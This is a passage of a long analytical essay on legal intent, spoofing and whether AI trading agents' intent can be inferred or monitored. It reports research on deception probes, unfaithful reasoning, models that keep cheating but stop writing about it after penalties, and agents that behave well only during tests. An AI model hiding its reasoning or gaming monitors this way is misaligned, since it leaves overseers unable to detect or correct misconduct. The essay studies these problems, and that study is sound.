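Past rulings also help more with open texture than with hidden intent. Once a court has ruled on one electric toy car, the park keeper can treat the next one the same way. Michael Coscia's conviction helped to establish what spoofing is, but each later case still needs its own evidence of whether the trader who cancelled a large order meant to cancel it all along.

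Hart's phrase "ignorance of fact" refers to lawmakers' inability to foresee what will happen. His theory does not cover an observer's inability to see what has already happened, though the phrase can suggest that it does. Congress foresaw exactly what Coscia did and had a fairly definite aim in forbidding it. The difficulty in his case was finding out what he wanted his orders to do.

The hidden fact need not be a thought. It may be a signed contract that permits a security tester to enter a server.

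Words about the mind can have a penumbra too. Suppose a trader offers to sell 100 contracts and sets the offer to cancel after two seconds. She would be glad to sell, but she knows that almost nobody will accept in that time. People who knew all this might still disagree about whether she has an "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", because she expects to cancel and has arranged to do so, but hopes that she won't have to. The Seventh Circuit's view of fill-or-kill orders suggests that she is not spoofing. The term is clear enough when applied to Coscia, who did not want his large orders to trade, but less clear when applied to her.

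The ambulance belongs in the top left cell of the table, with the car, because the keeper can see it and knows it is a vehicle. But if he may make an exception for emergencies, he needs to know whether there is one. An ambulance without its siren on might be answering a call or taking a short cut. An unlisted exception can therefore make a case depend on a hidden fact when it otherwise would not.

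### Offences with both problems

Harassment has both problems to an unusual degree. Owen texts Nadia every evening about her debt, and an investigator may not know whether she has asked him to stop. A letter or a recorded call could reveal that hidden fact. But even if the investigator learns that she asked him once, politely, and that he then sent two more texts, people who know all this could still disagree about whether his conduct was "oppressive" enough. The 547 calls to Amanda Roberts were much closer to the core.

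In *Eturas*, the case about the 3% cap on holiday discounts, different courts dealt with the two problems. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "concerted practice", and the national court had to find out what each agency had known.

Unauthorised access can also raise both problems. *Van Buren* left open whether a contract term can make access unauthorised, which is a question about meaning. A prosecutor may also have to find out what the intruder believed about his permission.

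This matters when an automated monitor makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports half of Owen's colleagues for harassment. If it had the whole history of each debt, the fault may lie in how it applies the word "harassment", and more examples of decided cases could help. If it saw only the texts, even an experienced judge would have to guess from them. More examples might then make its reports more confident without making them more accurate.

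### How do people apply the vehicle rule?

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of what people would say about bicycles and trucks, but psychologists and lawyers have since asked people directly. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as much better examples than others. They rate a car as a far better example of a vehicle than a surfboard. Zeifert argues in *Rethinking Hart* that the resemblance between Hart's open texture and prototype theory, which grew out of Rosch's research, is significant and not accidental. Rosch's results fit the idea of a core with less certain cases around it, but typicality ratings do not show how far a legal rule should extend.

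Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). They asked people whether someone had broken a rule in cases where its wording and purpose could conflict. Both affected the answers, but wording had more influence overall. People gave purpose more weight, and wording less, when the conditions encouraged quick, spontaneous judgment rather than analysis.

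The experiment supports Hart's account of how people use rules somewhat more than Fuller's. Fuller could reply that he was describing how judges ought to interpret the law, which no survey can settle. But the experiment still counts against his suggestion that people cannot apply a rule's words without consulting its purpose.

Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) used "vehicle" to examine two tools judges often rely on, dictionaries and large collections of everyday text. Neither reliably matched people's own judgments about what the word covers. Broad dictionary definitions tended to lead readers to include more things, and examples of common usage tended to lead them to include fewer. A judge deciding whether a canoe is a vehicle might get a different answer depending on which dictionary or database she used.

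Participants in all these studies were told what the object was or what had happened, so the results show how people deal with a doubtful word (the bottom left cell of the table), but not how well they can judge what someone intended.

### Can Hart's theory help with AI alignment?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to people's values or instructions. Caputo (2024) argues in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that alignment faces the problem Hart described. A developer may train a model on a principle such as "good for humanity", but the model interprets the principle using whatever it has learned about those words.

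In Caputo's reading of Hart, the law reduces this uncertainty through precedent. Each decision fixes the meaning of a phrase for one set of facts, and later judges can compare new facts with the earlier ones. Caputo proposes something similar for projects where the public chooses principles for a model. When someone supports a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the person would mark the ones that match what they meant.

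Suppose a voter supports the principle "Do not pester people". The examples might include one reminder about an unpaid bill, a reminder every evening for two weeks, and a single message to someone who had asked for no more. Another voter might mark the same examples for different reasons. Caputo borrows the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree on what to do in particular cases without agreeing on why.

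The proposal is a sketch, and its author says it still needs testing. He also points out that language models tend to produce likely examples, which are often close to a word's core, but voters' answers would be most useful for cases in the penumbra.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes a more formal way to use precedent, developed by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must therefore exclude a motor scooter that is just as dangerous, but it may not exclude a child's tricycle, which presents no such danger. The ranking does not settle the case of an ambulance, because no court has yet weighed an emergency against either reason. As courts decide more cases, their rankings settle more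 of the later ones.

Heydari and Leowald want a computer program to check legal arguments written in a formal language. The program could guarantee that the result of a calculation, such as a deadline, follows from the formalised rules. For open-textured questions, it could guarantee only that the argument includes every required step and that the steps connect properly, so people could still dispute the premises.

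Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, takes the comparison further by arguing that AI models in a real sense act like judges, because they interpret language and choose between courses of action. He quotes Hart's two reasons why rules cannot settle every case, but relies more on Sunstein and on Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should interpret the law through the principles that best justify it.

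Hart's own text gives a reason to be cautious about this comparison with judges. He gave the choice in the penumbra to courts and other officials, and wrote that private individuals "can only predict how courts will decide" and adjust their behaviour. An agent considering whether to send Nadia a fifteenth text is in the same position as someone at the park gate with a scooter. It is applying the rule to its own conduct and has no authority to settle what the rule means. Caputo could reply that the developers and voters have already exercised that authority by choosing the cases. This is a good reply for situations that closely resemble those cases, but the comparison was supposed to help most with situations that don't.

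A more serious objection to relying on precedents for offences like spoofing is that the voters' examples already state the relevant facts. Even if nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to post an order one intends to cancel, and the model learns this perfectly, an overseer who sees an order and a cancellation still does not know whether the trader intended to cancel when posting the order, because the order book does not record intent. Horty's method has the same limit, although it can handle facts that a court can establish, such as how fast a moped goes.

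Precedents can therefore help when the meaning of a word is doubtful, as in the bottom row of the table, but not when the observer cannot see a relevant fact. This limit is compatible with Caputo's aim, which was to clarify principles and leave room for disagreement about values, not to detect offences.

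## Can an AI agent have an intent, and would its behaviour show it?

A human trader who cancels an order had some intention when she placed it, even if the order book does not show what it was. If an AI agent placed the order, people disagree about whether it had any intention at all. This disagreement matters in practice because spoofing, fraud and unauthorised access all depend on a state of mind.

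### Offences defined by a reason

If a man's tree crushes his neighbour's shed, the damage is visible and a court only has to decide how far he is to blame. In a spoofing case, the court needs to know the trader's reason for cancelling an order to decide whether there was an offence at all, because cancelling is normally lawful. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, uses the term "basis intent" for legal tests that examine the basis on which someone acted. He warns that nobody can satisfy such a test if nobody can work out why an AI system made its decision.

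Ashton points out that this protects the owner of a trading agent, because a prosecutor could not show that the software had the required state of mind, and without that state of mind it is unclear whether any offence took place.

The owner may escape liability in other ways. Someone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses a crowbar, but the owner may only have told the agent to make money. A person can also be guilty of helping or encouraging another's crime, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so its owner cannot be its accomplice.

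### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2?

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to identify a state of mind behind trades that nobody had known about in advance. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had included an emergency price. If the software found too few prices to work from, it would offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate.

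In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left its order book almost empty. The exchange's software classified two customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their loans, and it bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

A contract can be void if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. The majority decided that the programmer's knowledge mattered, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and can generally do only what its programmer has told it to do. The court therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to profit from such mistakes. It found that he had not, because he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened,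 and it ruled in B2C2's favour.

The court also took into account anything the programmer or operator learned before the contract was made. A firm that notices its program exploiting other people's mistakes, and keeps it running for that reason, cannot rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

Determinism probably matters less than the court's wording suggests. A trained neural network can also give the same output for the same input every time, but its programmer did not choose those outputs and may be surprised by them. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had picked the price himself. For software that learns its behaviour, Ashton mentions a suggestion to adapt the ordinary law of agency, with the programmer as principal. A court that did this might have to decide what the software itself knew or intended.

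### Two agents with the same orders

Researchers have proposed several definitions of an agent's intent, which are easiest to compare on one case. Two firms each run an AI agent in the oil market where the spoofer traded. Each agent has a bid in the book for ten contracts at $70.01 and must decide whether to add three offers of 100 contracts each, which would expire after half a second.

If an agent adds the offers, the chance that somebody sells it the ten contracts rises from 20% to 80%, because other programs predict that the price will fall. There is also a 1% chance that somebody buys all 300. The agents differ only in their rewards.

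| | Reward if it buys the ten | Reward if it sells the 300 | Expected value of adding the offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | $200 | –$3,000 | $90 |
| Selling agent | $0 | $3,000 | $30 |

The buying agent is in the spoofer's position, and the selling agent is in the market maker's. The selling agent has 300 contracts to sell and bids for ten only because of its firm's agreement with the exchange. Both agents add offers to sell 300 contracts. Usually somebody sells each agent the ten contracts it bid for, nobody buys the 300 it offered, and the exchange records the same orders for both.

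### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ashton bases his definitions on criminal law. An agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, predicts that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, so a gunman who fires from very far away and expects to miss still intends to hit his target.

The agent also intends anything it must bring about as a means to its aim. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The man had good motives, but he intended to corrupt an official because his plan required it. The buying agent's plan similarly requires other traders to expect a fall in price, so it intends to mislead them even though they aren't part of its reward.

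The weak point is the definition of an aim. An agent has an aim if it desires the result, but Ashton also accepts an "implicit aim", which exists whenever the agent could have chosen something that it predicted was less likely to cause the result. If the selling agent predicts that its offers will help its small bid to trade, it meets this condition too, and so counts as intending the effect that makes the buying agent a spoofer. Ashton defends the rule by arguing that courts also infer aims from choices, but acknowledges that a self-driving car that applied it too strictly might never leave the garage. The rule still seems too broad for spoofing, because a prohibition on spoofing has to separate these two agents.

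*Oblique* intent covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain if its plan succeeds. Ashton's example is someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance. The bomb will probably fail and the passengers will survive, but the bomber still obliquely intends their deaths because they will almost certainly die if it works. Oblique intent roughly matches acting "knowingly" under the Model Penal Code.

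*Ulterior* intent concerns what the agent will do later, so it is the closest match to spoofing's "intent to cancel". The agent must already be committed to acting in a certain way if a certain situation arises, and must intend the result when it acts. Such a commitment is hard to prove in a person, but if an AI agent has finished learning and its policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed, a tester can simulate somebody starting to fill the agent's order and see whether it cancels.

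Ashton notes the awkward consequence that an agent whose fixed policy includes a crime in some rare situation might count as attempting that crime from the day its owner switches it on. That probably goes too far, because English law requires an attempt to be more than preparation, and switching an agent on may be only preparation.

### Would the agent still bother?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on the agent's preferences instead. Roughly, suppose an outcome would be the same whichever action the agent took, fixed at what it would have been under the chosen action. If the agent would then find some alternative at least as good as the chosen action, the outcome was part of the reason for the choice, and the agent intended to affect it.

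Suppose the buying agent knows that its small bid will trade 80% of the time whether or not it adds the large offers. The offers would then only add a 1% risk of losing $3,000, so the agent does better without them. It was therefore adding them in order to buy the ten contracts. The same knowledge makes no difference to the selling agent, which still gains $30 on average from its offers. This definition therefore distinguishes the two agents, which implicit aim did not.

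*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a similar definition for whole policies and uses it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. The paper also connects the definition to instrumental goals, which are results that an agent pursues because they help it get something else.

Definitions of this kind have the opposite weakness to Ashton's. Ashton says that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account never treats a side effect as intended, so under it the bomber did not intend the passengers' deaths. The definition may describe his reasons correctly, but a court that used it for murder would acquit him. For an offence that requires purpose, such as structuring, leaving out side effects is an advantage.

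### Measuring how hard a policy tries

A third approach needs no access to the agent's preferences. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare how likely an agent's policy makes an event with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could have achieved:

$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{agent}}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}.$$

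The intention-quotient $\rho$ is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as little as possible. Its denominator is the *scope of agency*, or how much difference the agent could have made. If the scope is small, the quotient is weak evidence of intent.

Their test case is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks its view. The researchers required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 as evidence of intentional behaviour. In the original collision the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to avoid the pedestrian. They therefore varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to create similar scenes in which the car's actions could make more difference.

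Three driving policies that had been nearly impossible to tell apart now looked different. One had an average quotient of 0.86, which the researchers counted as evidence of intent to hit the pedestrian. Another scored 0.14, evidence of the opposite. The third was still at 0.53 after 100 scenes, so the result was inconclusive.

The method works less well for the two oil agents. Both raise the chance of buying the ten contracts from the minimum of 20% to the maximum of 80%, so both have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.6. Under the method, this would be evidence that each acted to buy the ten. The method would also disregard the selling agent's real goal, because the agent can raise the chance of selling the 300 by only one percentage point. It would miss the goal of Ashton's gunman for the same reason.

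Changing the scene helps here too. In the changed version, other traders have become suspicious, so large offers now reduce the chance of buying the ten from 80% to 20%. A buying agent that understood this would leave out the offers and keep its quotient of 1, while the selling agent would add them anyway and its quotient would fall to 0.

### An agent that predicts nothing

All these definitions are harder to apply to a model-free agent, which learns from reward without learning to predict what its actions do. The Q-learning sellers in the pricing experiments were model-free. A model-free version of the buying agent might store the entry "in this situation, adding the offers is worth $90", but its table would not record that the $90 comes from buying ten contracts cheaply.

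Ashton's definition of direct intent, read literally, excludes this agent because it has no estimate of what its offers will cause. The definition of oblique intent also excludes it, because without such an estimate the agent doesn't regard any side effect as almost certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison needs probabilities for each outcome, and the table contains none. The intention-quotient can be calculated, because it needs only the agent's policy and a good model of its surroundings. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that without knowing an agent's beliefs, they can claim only incomplete evidence of intent.

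Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can have intentions. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward provides something like the want, and training provides something like the belief, since the agent came to choose the action more often because it had tended to produce the rewarded result. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

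They also compare such agents with people acting from habit. A driver who changes gear without thinking does so intentionally, although she predicts nothing at that moment. The comparison supports part of their case, but it is incomplete because the driver, unlike the table, could explain what changing gear is for if asked.

They conclude, more usefully, that the intent of a model-free agent can be judged only together with the environment in which it was trained. For the buying agent, this is the simulated market where it learned that adding offers was profitable. A firm that keeps the finished agent but deletes the training market may have lost the best evidence of why the agent acts as it does.

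A program that acts at random more clearly lacks intent. Two Swiss artists sent one, the Random Darknet Shopper, to buy things on illegal online markets for an exhibition, and it bought ecstasy tablets. It had no more reason to buy them than anything else on sale. Ashton similarly doubts that a learning agent intends the results of its early, random experiments.

### Do current agents have intentions at all?

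Bathaee writes that "Machines and computer programs have no intent", and that we can learn from them only what their makers or users wanted. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make the narrower claim that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They worry that rules that depend on intention might therefore let harmful uses of AI go unpunished, and they look for rules that do not.

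Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that the law has always used intent for more than describing what happens in someone's mind. Courts infer it, attribute it to people who may not have had it, and sometimes openly treat it as a fiction, because this helps them allocate blame and manage risk. On this view, a court can ask whether software functions as an intentional actor without deciding whether it has a mind. Companies are the obvious precedent, though a sceptic could answer that companies are made up of people who do have intentions.

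The two sides may disagree less than it seems. What an agent is like inside probably matters a great deal to whether it deserves punishment. But an exchange that only wants to separate decoys from real offers needs to know which result the agent's behaviour depends on, and it can use a functional definition of intent to find that out.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system functions like an intentional actor. Evaluators would give it planning tasks, interrupt them, and score it from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

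- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting tasks without being asked
- temporal commitment, or persisting over time
- coherence, or fitting its means to its ends

The average of the five scores would place the system at a level from 0 to 4, and developers would supervise it more closely at higher levels. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical program for drafting contracts would score about 3.0, or level 3. They say that nobody has validated the test and that systems might game it.

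The test might be useful for deciding how much autonomy to give a system, but it would not settle a charge of spoofing. The two oil agents would probably get the same score. Averaging can also hide a low score on the component that may matter most to a court. An agent that never anticipated anything would score 0 for foresight, but it would still average 3.0 if it scored 4 each for purpose, volition and commitment and 3 for coherence.

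### The same behaviour fits many goals

Even if an agent has a goal, its behaviour may not reveal what that goal is. This is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are usually many, and they always include one that gives zero reward for everything, because then every policy is equally good.

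The oil example shows how large it can be. Let $x$ be an agent's reward for buying the ten contracts and $y$ its reward for selling the 300. The offers raise the chance of the first by 0.6 and of the second by 0.01, so adding them is a best choice whenever

$$0.6x+0.01y\ge 0.$$

The buying agent ($x=200$, $y=-3{,}000$), the selling agent ($x=0$, $y=3{,}000$) and an agent that cares about nothing all meet this condition. More records of the same situation would not narrow the choice, because each would satisfy the same inequality.

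That calculation assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is the way the agent turns its reward into actions. If we don't assume the agent is competent, three explanations perfectly fit the behaviour of one that adds the offers. It might want to sell and be competent, it might want the exact opposite and choose the worst option every time, or it might want nothing and add offers out of habit.

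Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations does not, in general, rule out the odd ones, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's competence that cannot be learned from its behaviour.

Researchers who study human preferences normally assume that people do roughly what is best for them, with some random errors. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that these assumptions are very simple and will be wrong in most real situations. Jurors make a similar assumption about defendants. They have long experience of how people pursue what they want and how they fail, but no such experience of trading agents.

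### Taking away the small bid

An observer who can change the situation is in a much better position than one who can only collect more records. If a tester removes the bid for ten contracts, the offers can no longer help it to trade, and adding them is a best choice only if

$$0.01y\ge 0.$$

The buying agent now expects to lose $30 and should stop adding offers, while the selling agent should continue. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that, for agents whose choices are slightly random in a particular way, observations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward.

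AI agents are unusually easy to test this way. A judge in an English murder trial told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Nor could anyone rerun the same second of Michael Coscia's trading a thousand times, with and without his small order. A regulator with a copy of an agent could run almost exactly that test, but an exchange that receives only the agent's orders could not.

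The test still depends on the agent noticing that the bid has gone and responding sensibly. A model-free buying agent that had always had a bid in the book during training might keep adding offers from habit, and the tester would mistake it for an honest seller. The selling agent might also stop adding offers just because the situation was unfamiliar. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because an agent pursuing a surprising goal can behave the same way as one pursuing an ordinary goal clumsily.

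Using several different changes reduces the risk. The tester could restore the bid and raise the chance that somebody buys the 300 from 1% to 25%. The offers would then cost the buying agent $630 on average and earn the selling agent $750. If an agent drops its offers both when there is no bid to help and when buyers are eager, it is much more likely to be using them as decoys than to be confused.

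For agents that act from a fixed table, it may be better for the firm to train a fresh copy in a simulated market where other traders ignore the order book. If that copy never learns to add the offers, the original probably learned to add them because they influenced other traders. But training can turn out differently each time, so a single retrained copy would be weak evidence.

Both kinds of test also need a simulated market that reacts as the real one does. An agent that can recognise a test could behave well until it is over.

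### What can code, activations and written reasoning add?

A learned agent may have no rule like the ones Coscia's programmer described, but ordinary code often surrounds the learned part, and a cancellation rule in that code would be equally good evidence of intent.

The training objective is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because a reward for profit is compatible with both honest trading and spoofing. A reward that increased whenever large orders went unfilled, however, would be very hard to explain innocently. Instructions can be more informative, as they were for Erlei and Meub's experts, whose plans depended heavily on one sentence of the prompt. Both kinds of evidence also show what the principal wanted, which may matter more to a court.

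Researchers can also look inside a neural network. When a language model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple program called a probe can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a language model from Meta in several settings, including one where it hid insider trading from its manager. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. A probe also has to learn from examples already labelled as deceptive, and it is unclear who could supply those labels for a trading agent that produces no text.

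Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning seems to provide the statement of intent that is missing from order data, but it may leave out what actually influenced the action. An agent that writes "these offers will scare the others into selling" has described a decoy as plainly as Coscia did.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where an illegitimate shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to use the shortcut almost every time,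 but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models are no longer current, and newer ones may have different rates. The hints also took little thought to use, whereas an agent planning a long series of trades may need to write its plan down. Even so, the results suggest that reasoning which mentions only a wish to sell is weak evidence of innocence. Reasoning that describes a decoy is still strong evidence of one, particularly if the agent then places the orders it described.

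Training can make an agent's written reasoning even weaker evidence of its intent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. A second model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model in training for writing down its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it still cheated but stopped writing about it. A firm that trains its trading agent never to write about decoys could therefore end up with an agent that still uses them but leaves no written record of why.

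## Why can a list of forbidden actions not capture these offences?

An overseer who cannot trust an agent's written reasoning can still check a record of the agent's observable actions against a list of forbidden ones. For spoofing, one entry might be "a large order, cancelled within a second of a trade on the other side of the book". But if a lawful act and an unlawful one sometimes leave the same record, no such list can match the offence exactly.

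### Same record, same verdict

Let $h$ be the full history of a case, including what the actor wanted, knew and had permission to do, and let $r(h)$ be the part that reaches the record. A rule that uses only the record gives the verdict $f(r(h))$. For any two histories,

$$r(h_1)=r(h_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(r(h_1))=f(r(h_2)).$$

If the first history is an offence and the second is not, the rule is wrong about one of them.

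The spoofer and the market maker in the oil market left identical orders and cancellations, so a rule that flags one flags the other. This holds whether the rule $f$ is a short list, a statistical model or a language model that reads the log. Making the rule random doesn't help either. If it flags this record with probability $q$, it wrongly flags the market maker with probability $q$ and misses the spoofer with probability $1-q$, and these two probabilities always add up to 1.

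*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes a similar remark by Kyle and Viswanathan, who wrote in 2008 that a legal scheme and an illegal one might involve "identical behavior" and differ only in what the perpetrator has in mind.

A difference between two records helps identify an offence only if it relates to the actor's purpose or circumstances. Real records almost never agree to the microsecond, but many of their differences are irrelevant. The two traders' order numbers will differ, for example, and a rule that relied on them would be no better than a guess.

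Once such a pair exists, a rule of this kind cannot match the offence exactly. The rule may still be useful, depending on how common the pairs are and which verdict suits most of them. Suppose 100 sequences share a record and three of them are spoofing. Flagging them all would be wrong 97 times, while ignoring them all would miss the three offences. If 97 were spoofing, flagging them all would be wrong only three times, and a regulator might accept that.

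### A vodka company's shares

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a real case of this kind in *Michael J. Markowski and Joseph F. Riccio v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). Global America, a brokerage firm, handled the first public sale of shares in Mountaintop, an Alaskan vodka producer, in June 1990. Afterwards it kept bidding high prices for Mountaintop's securities and bought whatever other holders wanted to sell. When Global closed in January 1991, their price fell by about 75% in one day.

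Markowski, who ran Global, and Riccio, its trader, argued that they could not have manipulated the market because their bids and trades were real. The court agreed that such cases are hard, because a manipulator and an investor who sincerely believes in a company may both "amass huge inventories and place high bids" and differ only in purpose. The court still upheld the penalties, because Congress appeared to have decided that a trader's purpose alone can make trading illegal.

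The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relied on what Global's own staff said, rather than on the trades, as evidence of that purpose. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Markowski and Riccio were right to attack a regulator's analysis of Global's transactions. The chief operating officer recalled Riccio's explanation that he would not lower his bid because, if Global did so for one stock, holders would "hit us on all the stocks". Someone who strongly believed in the Alaskan vodka business could have made the same bids, but would have given a different reason.

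According to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, by Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, American federal appeals courts are sharply split on whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. Some courts might therefore reject a case built on real trades. The law firm Clifford Chance describes a case in which the Second Circuit called a trader's intent "the only factor distinguishing legitimate trading from manipulation".

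### What would a better record cure?

A list of forbidden actions can fail because the record of an action lacks the actor's purpose or the circumstances, or because the people who wrote the list did not foresee the case. Collecting more data helps much more with some of these failures than with others.

Of the things such a list leaves out, circumstances are the easiest to supply. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents that could change orders, bookings and accounts. Before each command ran, a separate program checked it against the company's database and a log of earlier events. The same command to exchange an item could fail this check before the customer confirmed the exchange and pass it afterwards. A list of forbidden commands could not make that distinction, because exchanging items is part of the agent's job.

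In tests with five models, the program stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 commands that involved something the customer did not own (some commands were both). Without the program, the agents carried out at least 33 commands that its rules forbade. With it, they carried out none, but that result was largely guaranteed because the same rules defined what counted as a violation.

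A language model also judged the conversations against the companies' full written policies. It found breaches in 9.7% of conversations without the program and in 5.6% to 6.5% with it. The judge can make mistakes, but some breaches were to be expected, since Sankar and colleagues had turned only part of each policy into rules that a check on commands could enforce.

A fuller record of what someone did is less help in showing why they did it. More orders from the same trader can make an innocent explanation unlikely, as Coscia's fill rates did, but someone still has to infer what the trader wanted. Another six months of Global's bids would have looked like the first six. The testimony about Riccio helped because it was a different kind of evidence. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be its instructions, or a test that shows which goal its behaviour depends on.

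More data does not help when the list omits an offence because nobody foresaw it. Suppose an exchange bases its list on Coscia, so every entry describes large orders that are quickly cancelled. A trader can also manipulate a price by "marking the close", which means trading near the end of the day to influence a stock's closing price. The Department of Justice explained in a court brief that buying shares then in order to raise the reported price gives investors false information about demand. Donald Koch, an investment adviser in a case before the D.C. Circuit (2015), made trades immediately before the market closed to raise the price of shares in three small banks. He could do this without decoy orders, so an overseer with a complete record of his trades would find nothing that matched the list.

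If the exchange adds an entry for purchases just before the close, it will also forbid legitimate purchases by index funds, which often buy then because they want to pay the closing price. The entry doesn't distinguish between purchases by their purpose. The exchange will also have to keep adding entries as people find new methods of manipulation. A speaker's slide in the *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019), from the futures industry association FIA, quotes the remark that these methods are "limited only by the ingenuity of man".

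### Peas, boxes and a vase

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people routinely fail to write one. Nobody can think of every situation, which is also one source of what Hart called open texture. Describing more situations takes time and money, and a court may be unable to observe or verify some of the facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court fill it when more is known.

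A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is probably incomplete, even though it looks complete. The parties are unlikely to have meant to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards designers give to AI agents are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. In an example they take from earlier work, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker with an equally short contract would walk round the vase, because courts, customs and her own sense of shame add unwritten terms to it.

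They conclude that AI agents will also need to draw on norms from outside their stated rewards. They don't think designers can simply install a fixed set of norms, because the right answer varies too much between situations. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody may mind if the vase breaks, unless it is sacred to those people.

A list of forbidden actions has the same gaps. An entry about vases does not cover a mirror, and a general entry about "damage" needs somebody to interpret it. If an agent is rewarded for profit and penalised only for listed actions, a list that covers only what is easy to measure could also push it towards misconduct that is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the similar example of a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they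 need.

The vase example is a little dated, because an agent built on a current language model has learned from a great deal of text what people expect of each other, and it may well go round the vase without being told. This knowledge could help with cases that nobody foresaw, but it would not help an overseer work out why a trader cancelled an order.

Two firms that cannot verify a fact cheaply can leave it out of their contract and agree on something easier to verify, such as a delivery date. Congress instead made spoofing depend on the trader's intent, which is hard to verify, and relies on investigations and trials to establish it. A program that only checks actions against a list has no comparable way to establish intent.

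### How many honest traders would the rule flag?

Whether an imperfect rule is worth having depends partly on how rare the offence is. Suppose an exchange records 1,000,000 order sequences, of which 1,000 are spoofing. A suspicious pattern appears in 90% of the spoofing sequences and in 5% of the rest. The rule flags 900 spoofing sequences and 49,950 honest ones, so the share of flagged sequences that are spoofing is

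$$\frac{900}{900+49{,}950}=\frac{900}{50{,}850}\approx 1.8\%.$$

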